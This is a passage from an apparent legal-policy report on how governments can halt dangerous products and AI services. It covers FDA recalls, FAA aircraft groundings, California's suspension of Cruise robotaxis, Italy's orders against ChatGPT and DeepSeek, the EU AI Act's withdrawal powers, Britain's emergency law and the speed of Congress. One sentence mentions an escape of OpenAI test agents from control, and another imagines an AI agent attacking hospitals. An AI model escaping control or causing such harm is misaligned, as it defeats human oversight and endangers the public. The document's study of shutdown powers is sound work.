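States have broader authority than federal agencies to issue emergency health orders, because they have a general power to protect health and do not need Congress to grant it. A state health officer might be able to close a local data centre if the state's emergency law allowed it, but the developer could then serve its users from another state.

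Workplace law could matter if an AI system were controlling dangerous machines, such as robots in a warehouse. Injuries from those robots would be a danger of the job, so OSHA would avoid the problem that defeated its vaccination rule. OSHA would probably be too slow if it had to write an emergency standard first, but for a single site, the Labor Department can ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger. The judge can issue an order without hearing the employer, but that order lasts at most five days.

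### Harm from a medical AI product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a real shutdown power, though only over the products it regulates. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless Congress has exempted that kind of software. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, many of them for reading medical scans. If one began to miss tumours, the agency could order a recall under 21 U.S.C. 360h(e):

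1. The FDA finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death.
2. It orders the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it.
3. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days of the order.
4. The FDA then cancels the order, keeps it or extends it to a recall. It cannot make the company take devices back from individual patients.

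The FDA seldom needs this power, because companies usually recall faulty devices voluntarily. A recall can also be a repair, which for software may mean an update. If a company did resist, the FDA would be in a much better position than the CDC was in 2021, because it would be using the power on a dangerous medical device, as Congress intended.

The order would cover the device but not necessarily the AI model it uses. If a hospital diagnostic tool relied on a model hosted by another developer, the FDA could make the company selling the tool withdraw it, but the developer could keep offering the model to everyone else. If the tool ran on a hospital's own computers, it would stop only when the hospital followed the company's instruction to switch it off.

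The FDA would find it harder to act against a general-purpose chatbot that gave fatal medical advice. The developer would say it never intended the chatbot as a medical device, and the FDA would have to prove otherwise from the company's marketing and design choices. In 2016 Congress also exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the reasoning themselves. The FDA can bring a type of exempt software back under its control if it finds a serious danger, but it has to invite public comment first.

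The FDA might prefer to ban a chatbot's medical uses and allow its other uses. It tried something similar in March 2020, when it banned electric-shock devices for treating self-injury and aggression but not for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking. In July 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban because the statute then let the agency ban a device but not one use of it. Congress changed the statute in December 2022, almost a year and a half later.

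## Grounding aircraft and suspending robotaxis: regulators that license the product

The FDA can stop a dangerous medical device quickly because it already regulates the device. Aviation regulation works similarly, on a larger scale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has grounded whole fleets of airliners within days of an accident, and one grounding lasted 20 months without any court lifting it.

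Every type of airliner needs the FAA's approval, called a type certificate, before it can carry passengers. Farrar's *The FAA Stamp of Approval* compares this certificate to a warranty that the design is safe. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and 49 U.S.C. 44702 lets the FAA certify pilots, manufacturers, airlines and airports as well. An airline that ignored a grounding would put its own certificate at risk.

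### Three ways to ground an aircraft

| Order | Legal basis today | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency airworthiness directive | 49 U.S.C. 44701 and 14 C.F.R. part 39 | Bans flights until the operator completes an inspection, repair or other change | Boeing 737-9, 2024 |
| Emergency order of prohibition | 49 U.S.C. 40113 and 46105(c) | Bans flights by a named model until the FAA lifts the order | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 |
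| Emergency suspension of a type certificate | 49 U.S.C. 44709 | Withdraws approval of the design | McDonnell Douglas DC-10, 1979 |

An airworthiness directive is legally a rule. In an emergency, the FAA sends it directly to the aircraft's operators, who must obey as soon as they receive it. The agency publishes it later, using the good-cause exception to skip advance public comment. In November 2025, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) invited comments on a ban on MD-11 flights after the ban had taken effect.

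An order of prohibition needs even less procedure. Under section 46105(c), an administrator who "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" can issue orders immediately, "with or without notice". The FAA must then begin a proceeding on the emergency.

When the FAA suspends a type certificate, it is judging the manufacturer's design. Section 44709 normally requires the agency to let the certificate holder answer its reasons before the suspension, but not in an emergency.

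### The DC-10 and the passengers' lawsuit

On May 25, 1979, an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it left Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. Three days later the FAA grounded the 138 U.S. DC-10s until airlines had inspected them, according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus, 2023), an official history of the agency. The airlines quickly finished the inspections and resumed flying. Suspicion then fell on a maintenance shortcut. Some airlines had used a forklift to remove the engine together with its pylon, the structure that joins it to the wing, although the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended removing them separately.

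The Airline Passengers Association asked a federal court in Washington to ground the DC-10 until the FAA knew why the engine had come off. On June 4 Judge George Hart refused, because he thought a grounding would have an "absolutely tremendous" impact on travellers. The next day another judge, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the FAA to ground the planes that night. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, he reasoned that passengers could suffer "irreparable damage", while "all the airlines lose is money". The government objected, and by Kraus's account Robinson rescinded his order at 9:30 p.m. Time reports that he only postponed it until a hearing the following day.

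About an hour and a half later, FAA officials learned that two DC-10s had cracks that seemed unrelated to forklifts. Agency lawyers worked through the night on a suspension order. The FAA's spokesman recalled wanting to be "damn sure that what you're doing can't be overturned in court". Administrator Langhorne Bond suspended the type certificate at about 5:45 a.m. on June 6, and an FAA official handed the order to McDonnell Douglas's president in Los Angeles before dawn.

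Bond could ground the DC-10 without proving that it was unsafe. His order, which the NTSB (1979) reproduced in its accident report, stated only that the aircraft "may not" meet the certification standards. The suspension would last until the FAA found that the aircraft met them.

Time reported that McDonnell Douglas called the decision "extreme and unwarranted" and protested that only one version of the aircraft had shown the defects. The company had some reason to complain, because the FAA later decided that faulty maintenance had caused the cracks in those two aircraft after all, although a different crack in a United Airlines DC-10 apparently had another cause.

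The FAA spent the next five weeks checking the design, the factory and the airlines' maintenance. Its design review grew to more than 1,000 people, including the manufacturer's own engineers. On July 13 the agency lifted the suspension and ordered repeated pylon inspections and changes to the system that warns pilots of a stall. The Press' *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* reported that Judge Robinson required a 24-hour delay before flights resumed so that he could review the FAA's findings.

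### Groundings since 2013

| Aircraft | Accident or incident | Order | Return approved | Time grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | May 25, 1979 | June 6, 1979, after an inspection order on May 28 | July 13, 1979 | 37 days |
| Boeing 787 | January 7 and 16, 2013 | January 16, 2013 | April 26, 2013 | 100 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019 | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 | 616 days |
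| Boeing 737-9 with door plugs | January 5, 2024 | January 6, 2024 | January 24, 2024 | 18 days |
| MD-11 | November 4, 2025 | November 8, 2025 | May 11, 2026 | 184 days |
| Airbus A320 family | October 30, 2025 | November 28, 2025 | When each aircraft had the fix | Hours or days for most |

Two 787 batteries failed within nine days, one on a parked aircraft in Boston and one on a flight that had to make an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the six U.S. 787s on the day of the second failure, and other regulators did the same. In April the FAA accepted a redesigned battery in a sealed steel box that would vent smoke outside the aircraft. Investigators had not established exactly why the batteries failed, but the FAA was satisfied that another failure would not endanger the aircraft. A regulator could likewise allow an AI system to return to service after its developer had contained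 a fault, even if nobody could fully explain it.

The 737 MAX case shows that an agency can have the power to act quickly and still act too late. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data caused automatic flight-control software to push its nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that only required airlines to revise the instructions for pilots. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

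On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the model within a day, and European regulators followed on March 12. That evening the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. The FAA issued its order of prohibition on March 13, citing new satellite data and physical evidence that linked the two crashes. By then Boeing had also recommended a grounding.

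People died because the FAA waited for firmer evidence, which supports the argument for acting on an uncertain danger. The agency also depended on Boeing for much of what it knew. According to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*, reviews after the DC-10 and MAX crashes both found that the FAA had too few experts and relied heavily on manufacturers. An AI regulator would probably have the same problem.

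The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Nobody died, but the agency grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day. It approved an inspection procedure less than three weeks later.

In November 2025 an engine and its pylon came off a UPS MD-11 cargo plane as it left Louisville, Kentucky, much as they had from the DC-10 in 1979. The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10. The crash killed 14 people, according to BSS's *MD-11, aircraft in fatal crash, cleared for US flight once more* (2026). Four days later the FAA banned further flights until operators had inspected and repaired their aircraft. Bloomberg's *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet’s Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025) reported that the agency thought other MD-11s were likely to have similar conditions. The FAA soon extended the ban to the DC-10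 and its converted version, the MD-10, because their engine mountings were similar (AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*).

The ban lasted six months. On April 24, 2026, Representative Morgan McGarvey of Kentucky urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently (McGarvey, 2026). Seventeen days later, the agency approved Boeing's procedure for returning it to service. FedEx resumed MD-11 flights immediately, according to ch-aviation's *FedEx resumes MD-11F ops after FAA's clearance*, while UPS had already retired its MD-11s.

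### Rolling back the A320's software

The closest aviation parallel to an order against an AI model came three weeks after the MD-11 grounding. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had suddenly pitched down and diverted to Florida, where at least 15 people needed medical treatment. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version.

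On Friday, November 28, Airbus told airlines to act, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive. The European agency took the lead because it had certified the A320's design. The directive required affected aircraft to have a safe computer before their next normal flight. Until then, they could fly only without passengers, and only to a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA issued a matching directive for American aircraft.

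About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, more than half of the A320 family in service. On most of them, mechanics reinstalled the previous software version, which took two or three hours per aircraft. Roughly 1,000 older aircraft appeared to need new hardware. The Colombian airline Avianca said the order affected more than 70 percent of its fleet, and it stopped selling tickets for travel over the next ten days. Other airlines did most of the work overnight. By Monday, December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

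Regulators forced a worldwide software rollback in a weekend without shutting down the product for long. They could do this because Airbus still had an earlier version they had approved, and because every aircraft had an identifiable operator. The developer of a hosted AI model could restore the previous version even faster, since it controls the servers. If the older model did not have the same flaw, ordering a rollback would be much less disruptive than ordering a complete shutdown.

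### Who reviews a grounding

Since 2000 there has been a quick way to challenge some emergency orders. It runs through the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and also hears appeals against the FAA:

1. Within 48 hours of receiving the order, the affected person can ask the NTSB to decide whether there is an emergency that requires the order to take effect at once.
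2. The NTSB has five days to rule.
3. If it finds no such emergency, it suspends the order during the appeal. Otherwise the order stays in force.
4. The NTSB has to decide the full appeal within 60 days of its filing.

Before the change, no administrative body could review the FAA's finding of an emergency, according to the NTSB's *Practice and procedures*. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* lists pilots' unions, airlines and business-aviation groups among the law's supporters, who wanted "due process" for certificate holders "where now none exists". But the first review is limited, because the judge assumes the FAA's factual allegations are true, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*. A company that disputes those facts would therefore have to rely mainly on the full appeal.

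The procedure is also limited to orders that change, suspend or revoke certificates. It appears in section 44709, which deals with those orders, and the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines an emergency order for this purpose as one issued under that section. Another suspension like the DC-10's would qualify, because the section applies to type certificates. The procedure does not cover airworthiness directives or orders of prohibition, and none of the FAA groundings since 2013 would have qualified.

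Anyone challenging those orders must file in a federal appeals court within 60 days, under 49 U.S.C. 46110. The court can suspend the order while it considers the case, but there is no five-day deadline. It accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Anyone adapting the aviation system for AI would need to make the fast review cover the orders officials actually use. This matters for the review clock in the AI Kill Switch Act.

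Courts have overturned only one of the American flight bans described here, and only after it had ended. That ban, the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* (1979), was issued on the evening of June 6 and extended the DC-10 grounding to foreign aircraft flying to or from the United States. European regulators began approving their own DC-10s for flight again on June 19, after agreeing on an inspection programme, but the FAA barred those aircraft from the United States until July 13. The Press reported that the grounding cost Air New Zealand alone $7.5 million.

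British Caledonian and three other foreign airlines sued while the ban was in force and won two years later. In *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that the FAA had violated a treaty that requires countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates unless the issuing country's standards fall below an international minimum. The FAA had never claimed that Europe's standards did. The government relied on another article of the treaty that allows emergency flight bans, but the court read that article as covering dangers in a particular area, such as conditions on the ground, and not doubts about one type of aircraft.

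The government had also argued that the case was moot. The court disagreed because five weeks was too short to complete a lawsuit and the FAA still claimed the power to do it again.

McDonnell Douglas nearly got the grounding lifted sooner. It appealed to the NTSB nine days after the suspension, and a hearing began on July 2. Kraus writes that board members halted the hearing at lunchtime, and that the case became moot when the FAA lifted the order. But Bloxham (1979), in *Blow to DC10 hopes*, reported on July 12 that the NTSB's judge had decided to end the grounding in 48 hours unless the FAA appealed successfully. Either way, the aircraft stayed grounded until the FAA lifted its order.

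This record is weaker evidence of judicial approval than it looks, because few companies have asked a court to lift a grounding. A manufacturer needs the regulator's help to return its aircraft to service, and it has little to gain from telling passengers that a judge overruled the regulator. Sometimes the manufacturer wants the grounding too. *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* (Broderick, 2025) reports that Boeing recommended grounding the MD-11 before the FAA required it.

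### California's suspension of Cruise

Robotaxis are among the few deployed AI systems that already need a licence. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a human driver on public roads, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had both in 2023.

On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

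The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials only the video up to the initial stop, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had internet problems, and that they had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

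The suspension took effect immediately, but the DMV issued it 22 days after the crash, mostly because officials did not know what had happened. The second reason also gave the DMV a firmer basis for its decision, because the agency did not have to settle every technical question about the software to conclude that a company that withheld important facts should not keep its permit.

The order covered only driverless cars in California. Cruise could still test there with a human behind the wheel. Its robotaxis in Texas and Arizona ran for two more days, until the company stopped them voluntarily. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had caused the dragging. It did not challenge the suspension in court. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

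### What a licence adds

A regulator that has licensed a product has clear authority to halt its use. The FAA acts under laws that Congress wrote for the purpose, unlike the CDC when it banned evictions. The FAA also has technical files, operators' names and published standards before an accident happens. Anthropic had no comparable standard to meet in June 2026.

Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the company. To shut down a product that needs no licence, a government may have to show that the product is dangerous. If the product does need a licence, the regulator can suspend it on reasonable doubt, and the company then has to show that the product meets the standard. This helps an order issued quickly last for months, as the MD-11 ban did, instead of failing when officials have to produce their evidence.

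The same advantage makes mistakes last longer. The ban on foreign DC-10s was illegal, but it was not ended early. An AI company that needed a licence for every new model would also be reluctant to sue the agency that issued the licences. That reluctance would worry anyone who thinks the government punished Anthropic for its opinions. Published standards and a quick independent review would reduce the danger, especially if the reviewer could examine the facts.

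No federal law requires a licence to release a general-purpose AI model, so officials who want to stop one have to use a power from another field, as Commerce did with export controls. Congress could create a licence, but it would be harder to design than a type certificate. Engineers broadly agree on what a safe airliner must do, and an airliner has one main use. People use the same AI model to write letters, treat patients and look for flaws in software, and a model that is safe for one use may not be safe for another.

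Enforcement would also be uneven. Regulators have several ways to ground an airliner because it cannot operate commercially without a certified crew and airline. Open-weight models have no such checkpoints, so the power a licence gives the government would be most durable over hosted models. The easiest AI systems to stop may remain those inside cars, aircraft and medical devices that already need approval.

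## European and British powers over AI services

No European country licenses general-purpose chatbots either, but Italy's data-protection authority has used existing privacy law to order several to stop. Since August 2026 the European Union has also had the power to withdraw AI models, and Britain has a general emergency law that could probably be used to close a data centre.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

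The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Italy's authority, the Garante, is a four-member board independent of the government. It used this power against Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023 and against ChatGPT in March.

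On March 20, 2023, a ChatGPT data breach exposed some users' personal data and queries. Ten days later Pasquale Stanzione, president of Italy's data protection authority (the Garante), ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT could hardly serve users without handling their accounts and messages, so the order amounted to a national shutdown. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's reasons: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13.

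The order took effect when OpenAI received it. By April 1 Sam Altman had announced that the company would "of course defer" to Italy and stop offering ChatGPT there immediately, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Because Stanzione had acted alone, the order would lapse unless the full board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). It did so on April 8.

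OpenAI's managers had met the board by video three days earlier, and the company asked it to lift the ban. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30, and the ban would be suspended once it did. They included these changes:

- OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data for training.
- People in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, had to be able to object to that use and to have false information about them corrected or erased.
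- The company could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest".
- Users in Italy had to state their age, and ChatGPT had to turn away minors.

The other two conditions, a media campaign and a plan for checking ages properly, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned 29 days after the order, on April 28.

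None of the Garante's conditions limited what the model could do or required OpenAI to retrain it, so a quick return was possible. Privacy law would be a poor fit for a regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons, since a company could meet every condition and still offer a dangerous model.

### DeepSeek and the limits of a national order

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot how they used Italians' data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned them from processing the data of people in Italy, and the ban took effect when they received the order. The Garante objected that DeepSeek stored the data in China, published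 its privacy policy only in English and had no representative in the EU. It called the ban "definitive" although it was only beginning its investigation.

The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but it could not switch off servers in China. On the day of the order, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but people with existing accounts could still log in through the website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models. The order covered only the two companies' processing, so an Italian firm could keep running a copy on its own machines.

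### What the Rome court decided

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its early operation of ChatGPT and ordered it to pay for a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the Garante's entire decision.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante was the wrong authority to fine OpenAI, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. When a company has its main European base in one EU country, that country's authority normally leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before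 that recognition. The judge, Damiana Colla, answered that nobody would know which authority was in charge if that depended on whether each violation had ended.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, in which case nobody could punish that conduct. It adds that about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU base. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all their pending fines by opening an EU base. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Garante could still appeal when the court ruled.

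The ruling did not concern the 2023 ban, and national authorities still have an emergency power. Colla noted that Article 66 of the GDPR allows any authority concerned to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Those measures apply only in the authority's own country and last at most three months. If the Garante wanted to suspend ChatGPT today, it would probably have to use Article 66 and show that it could not wait for the Irish data protection authority to act.

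### Withdrawing a model under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI directly, with separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and for the AI systems that companies build with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a model's provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as also ending use by existing customers. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

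The Commission would normally demand documents and test the model first. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider promises adequate safeguards, the Commission can make those promises binding and close the case. Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a risk, but not before it asks for a withdrawal. A provider would still argue that withdrawing an untested model did not meet the article's general condition that measures be "necessary and appropriate". The provider also has a right to at least 10 working days to respond, unless urgency makes that impossible. A withdrawal within days is therefore legally conceivable, but the Commission would have to defend skipping almost every usual step.

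The power in Article 93 has applied since August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed important duties for high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not postpone Article 93. No withdrawal or recall under the article appears to have become public.

Christakis (2026) observes in *The Anthropic episode* that European politicians denounced the June order against Anthropic as a kill switch, although European officials would have come under pressure to act on a similar warning. They would have had to find another power to do so, because Article 93 would not apply for another seven weeks.

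Article 93 may not cover an accident like the escape of OpenAI's test agents. The Act mostly regulates models that a company has put on the European market, and withdrawing a model that had not yet been released would make little sense. A withdrawal also could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model.

### Market surveillance of risky systems

The Act adapts the procedure that European countries use for unsafe toys and machinery. It applies to an AI system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the steps:

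1. A national authority with good reason to suspect such a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company gets 15 working days at most, and the authority can set a shorter deadline.
3. If the company fails to act, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states.
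4. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system does something the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries have to take suitable measures too.

A provisional ban stays in force while other countries consider it, so that delay favours the authority. The evaluation takes the most time. The authority also has fewer duties to enforce while those for high-risk systems are on hold.

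This route also opened on August 2, 2026, but the amending law excluded the best-known chatbots from it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that thinks one of these systems breaks the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

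The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it formally decides that a system breaks the rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office can then order changes and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. The law also gives the office the general powers of a market-surveillance authority, including the power to tell internet companies to restrict access to a website when nothing else will remove a serious risk. That power could matter if a foreign developer ignored an order.

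Putting one office in charge keeps the 27 member states from making different decisions about the same chatbot, but it means they can't always act as quickly as Italy did in 2023. An official in Rome who wants to stop ChatGPT on safety grounds now has to persuade officials in Brussels. On privacy grounds, the official can still use Article 66 of the GDPR.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's privacy regulator has powers similar to the Garante's, but the AI Act does not apply there. Britain's broadest emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament votes on them.

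The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare can mean deaths or disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money or energy. The event can happen abroad, so an AI agent that was disabling British hospitals from a foreign server could qualify. The emergency must at least be about to occur, so a model that might become dangerous next year would not qualify.

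Ministers would proceed as follows:

1. They ask the King to make the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone.
2. Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that they are necessary and urgent, and that existing law would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.
3. A minister puts them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days unless both the House of Commons and the House of Lords approve them.
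4. They expire after 30 days in any case. Ministers can make new ones, which again need Parliament's approval.

If Parliament is on a long break, it has to return within days. The two Houses can also amend the regulations or cancel them early.

The Act does not mention data centres, but its wording is easily broad enough to cover them. Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including prohibiting specified activities and requisitioning or destroying property, with or without compensation. Ministers could therefore order an operator near London to switch off named machines and their backup power, although the maximum prison sentence for disobeying is only three months. The order would have to be proportionate, and a judge could quash it for violating human rights. Closing a whole building that also served hospitals and banks would be much harder to justify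 than stopping one customer's servers.

Ministers would also have to explain why ordinary law was not enough. One such law is section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, which lets them direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's network or communications service to protect public safety or national security. Unlike the American power over wire facilities, this power does not require a war or threat of war. Using it might cut off a data centre's connection but would leave the computers running.

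Ministers did not use the 2004 Act even for Covid-19. They relied on public-health law and a new statute, partly because they thought there was time to pass one. No court has therefore had to decide how much an emergency regulation can do to a private company.

Britain has no dedicated AI law that would provide a narrower power, and its AI Security Institute can test models but cannot order a developer to withdraw one. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On November 30 he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to pursue an agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

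### How these powers compare with the American ones

| Power | Time to take effect | Who can end the order | Reach over a model run abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian privacy order | On receipt; OpenAI complied within about two days | The Garante or an Italian court | Service to people in Italy |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Probably weeks or months; days if urgent | The Commission or the EU's courts | Supply to the EU market |
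| British emergency regulations | Potentially hours | Ministers, Parliament or a court | British networks and companies, but not the foreign servers |
| US export-control letter of June 2026 | Less than five hours | The Commerce Department, Congress by passing a law, or a court on narrow grounds | Foreign users of an American company's model, wherever its servers are |

Other countries also let a few officials act within hours, as the United States does. In Italy, Stanzione alone signed the order against ChatGPT. The bigger difference is that Italian and British emergency orders end unless they are confirmed. Stanzione needed his colleagues' approval within a month, and a British minister would need Parliament's within about a week. Lutnick's letter needed no such confirmation. The government's usual majority in the Commons weakens the British check, but ministers would still have to defend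 the order in public soon after making it.

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the ChatGPT ban disproportionate, but he had no power to lift it because the regulator was independent of politicians. An independent regulator is less likely to punish a company for its opinions, but it may also give less weight to national security than a minister would.

Courts offer a slower remedy. The Rome court took more than a year to annul OpenAI's fine, although it suspended payment within weeks of the company's request. A company that challenges a Commission decision in the EU's courts must obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

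The American government's main advantage is that many of the leading developers are American. It could make Anthropic withdraw Fable everywhere, while a European order would have removed the model only from Europe. Removal from Europe is enough if the danger comes from local users or from what the company does with their data. But if an AI agent on a server in Virginia were attacking hospitals in Milan, cutting off Italian customers would not stop the attack. Italian officials could block the agent's connections and warn the hospitals, but they would need help from the developer, the data centre or the US government to get the server switched off.

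## How fast legislatures act, and whether they can undo an emergency order

Unlike a British minister, an American president does not need the legislature to confirm an emergency order. Congress therefore has to take the initiative, either to authorise a shutdown or to stop one it thinks unjustified. It has passed emergency laws within days at the president's request, but has almost never ended an emergency against the president's wishes.

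### Four laws that Congress passed in days

The days below run from the date the White House or Senate leaders put a proposal to Congress until the president signed the law.

| Law | Proposal | Signature | Days | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of military force, 2001 | September 12 | September 18 | 6 | 420–1 | 98–0 |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | September 20 | October 3 | 13 | 263–171, after a 205–228 defeat | 74–25 |
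| CARES Act (Covid-19 relief), 2020 | March 19 | March 27 | 8 | Voice vote | 96–0 |
| Law to prevent a rail strike, 2022 | November 28 | December 2 | 4 | 290–137 | 80–15 |

The day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House sent Congress a draft law on military force, seeking authority to pre-empt any future terrorism against the United States. Congress allowed force only against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had harboured them, but presidents of both parties later used the law against groups that did not exist in 2001.

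In 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion in a three-page draft that barred courts from reviewing how it spent the money. The House rejected a longer version on September 29, and the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day, its largest one-day point drop until then. The Senate added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance, and four days after the defeat the House passed the bill with 58 more votes than it got the first time. Congress used the extra days to add checks, and the final law allowed some court review, created oversight bodies and released the money in stages.

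Senate Democrats blocked the CARES Act twice in March 2020 while they negotiated over aid to hospitals and oversight of loans to large companies. Congress passed the rail law faster because negotiators had already agreed on its main terms in a September 2022 settlement. Members of four of the twelve rail unions rejected the settlement, and President Biden asked Congress to impose it before a strike could begin on December 9.

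All four laws had the support of the president and leaders in both parties. Committees played little part. In the Senate, leaders persuaded every senator to accept limits on debate, which avoided the usual delays. Members also knew what would happen if they waited, because the disaster had already begun or a strike date had been set.

### Why a shutdown would be harder to pass

Most of these laws gave out money or authority and spread the cost across all taxpayers. A law to shut down an AI model would take something away from a developer, its investors and its customers. Because they would know exactly what they stood to lose, they would have more reason to lobby than the people the law protected, who might never know they had been in danger. They would also need to persuade only a few senators.

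The rail law is a partial counterexample. The workers who wanted to strike for paid sick leave were also well organised, and Congress overruled them in four days. But the law kept the trains running as usual, and the workers received a pay rise. Shutting down a model would disrupt the hospitals and businesses that use it, so opponents could argue that the shutdown was adding to the emergency.

A single senator who refuses to limit debate can delay a bill by several days. Even if leaders have the 60 votes to end debate, they have to wait a day after asking for that vote, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow it. They may have to do this twice, first to take up the bill and then to pass it. If a law named one company, that company could also challenge it as a bill of attainder, a legislative punishment without trial, although TikTok lost that argument in 2024.

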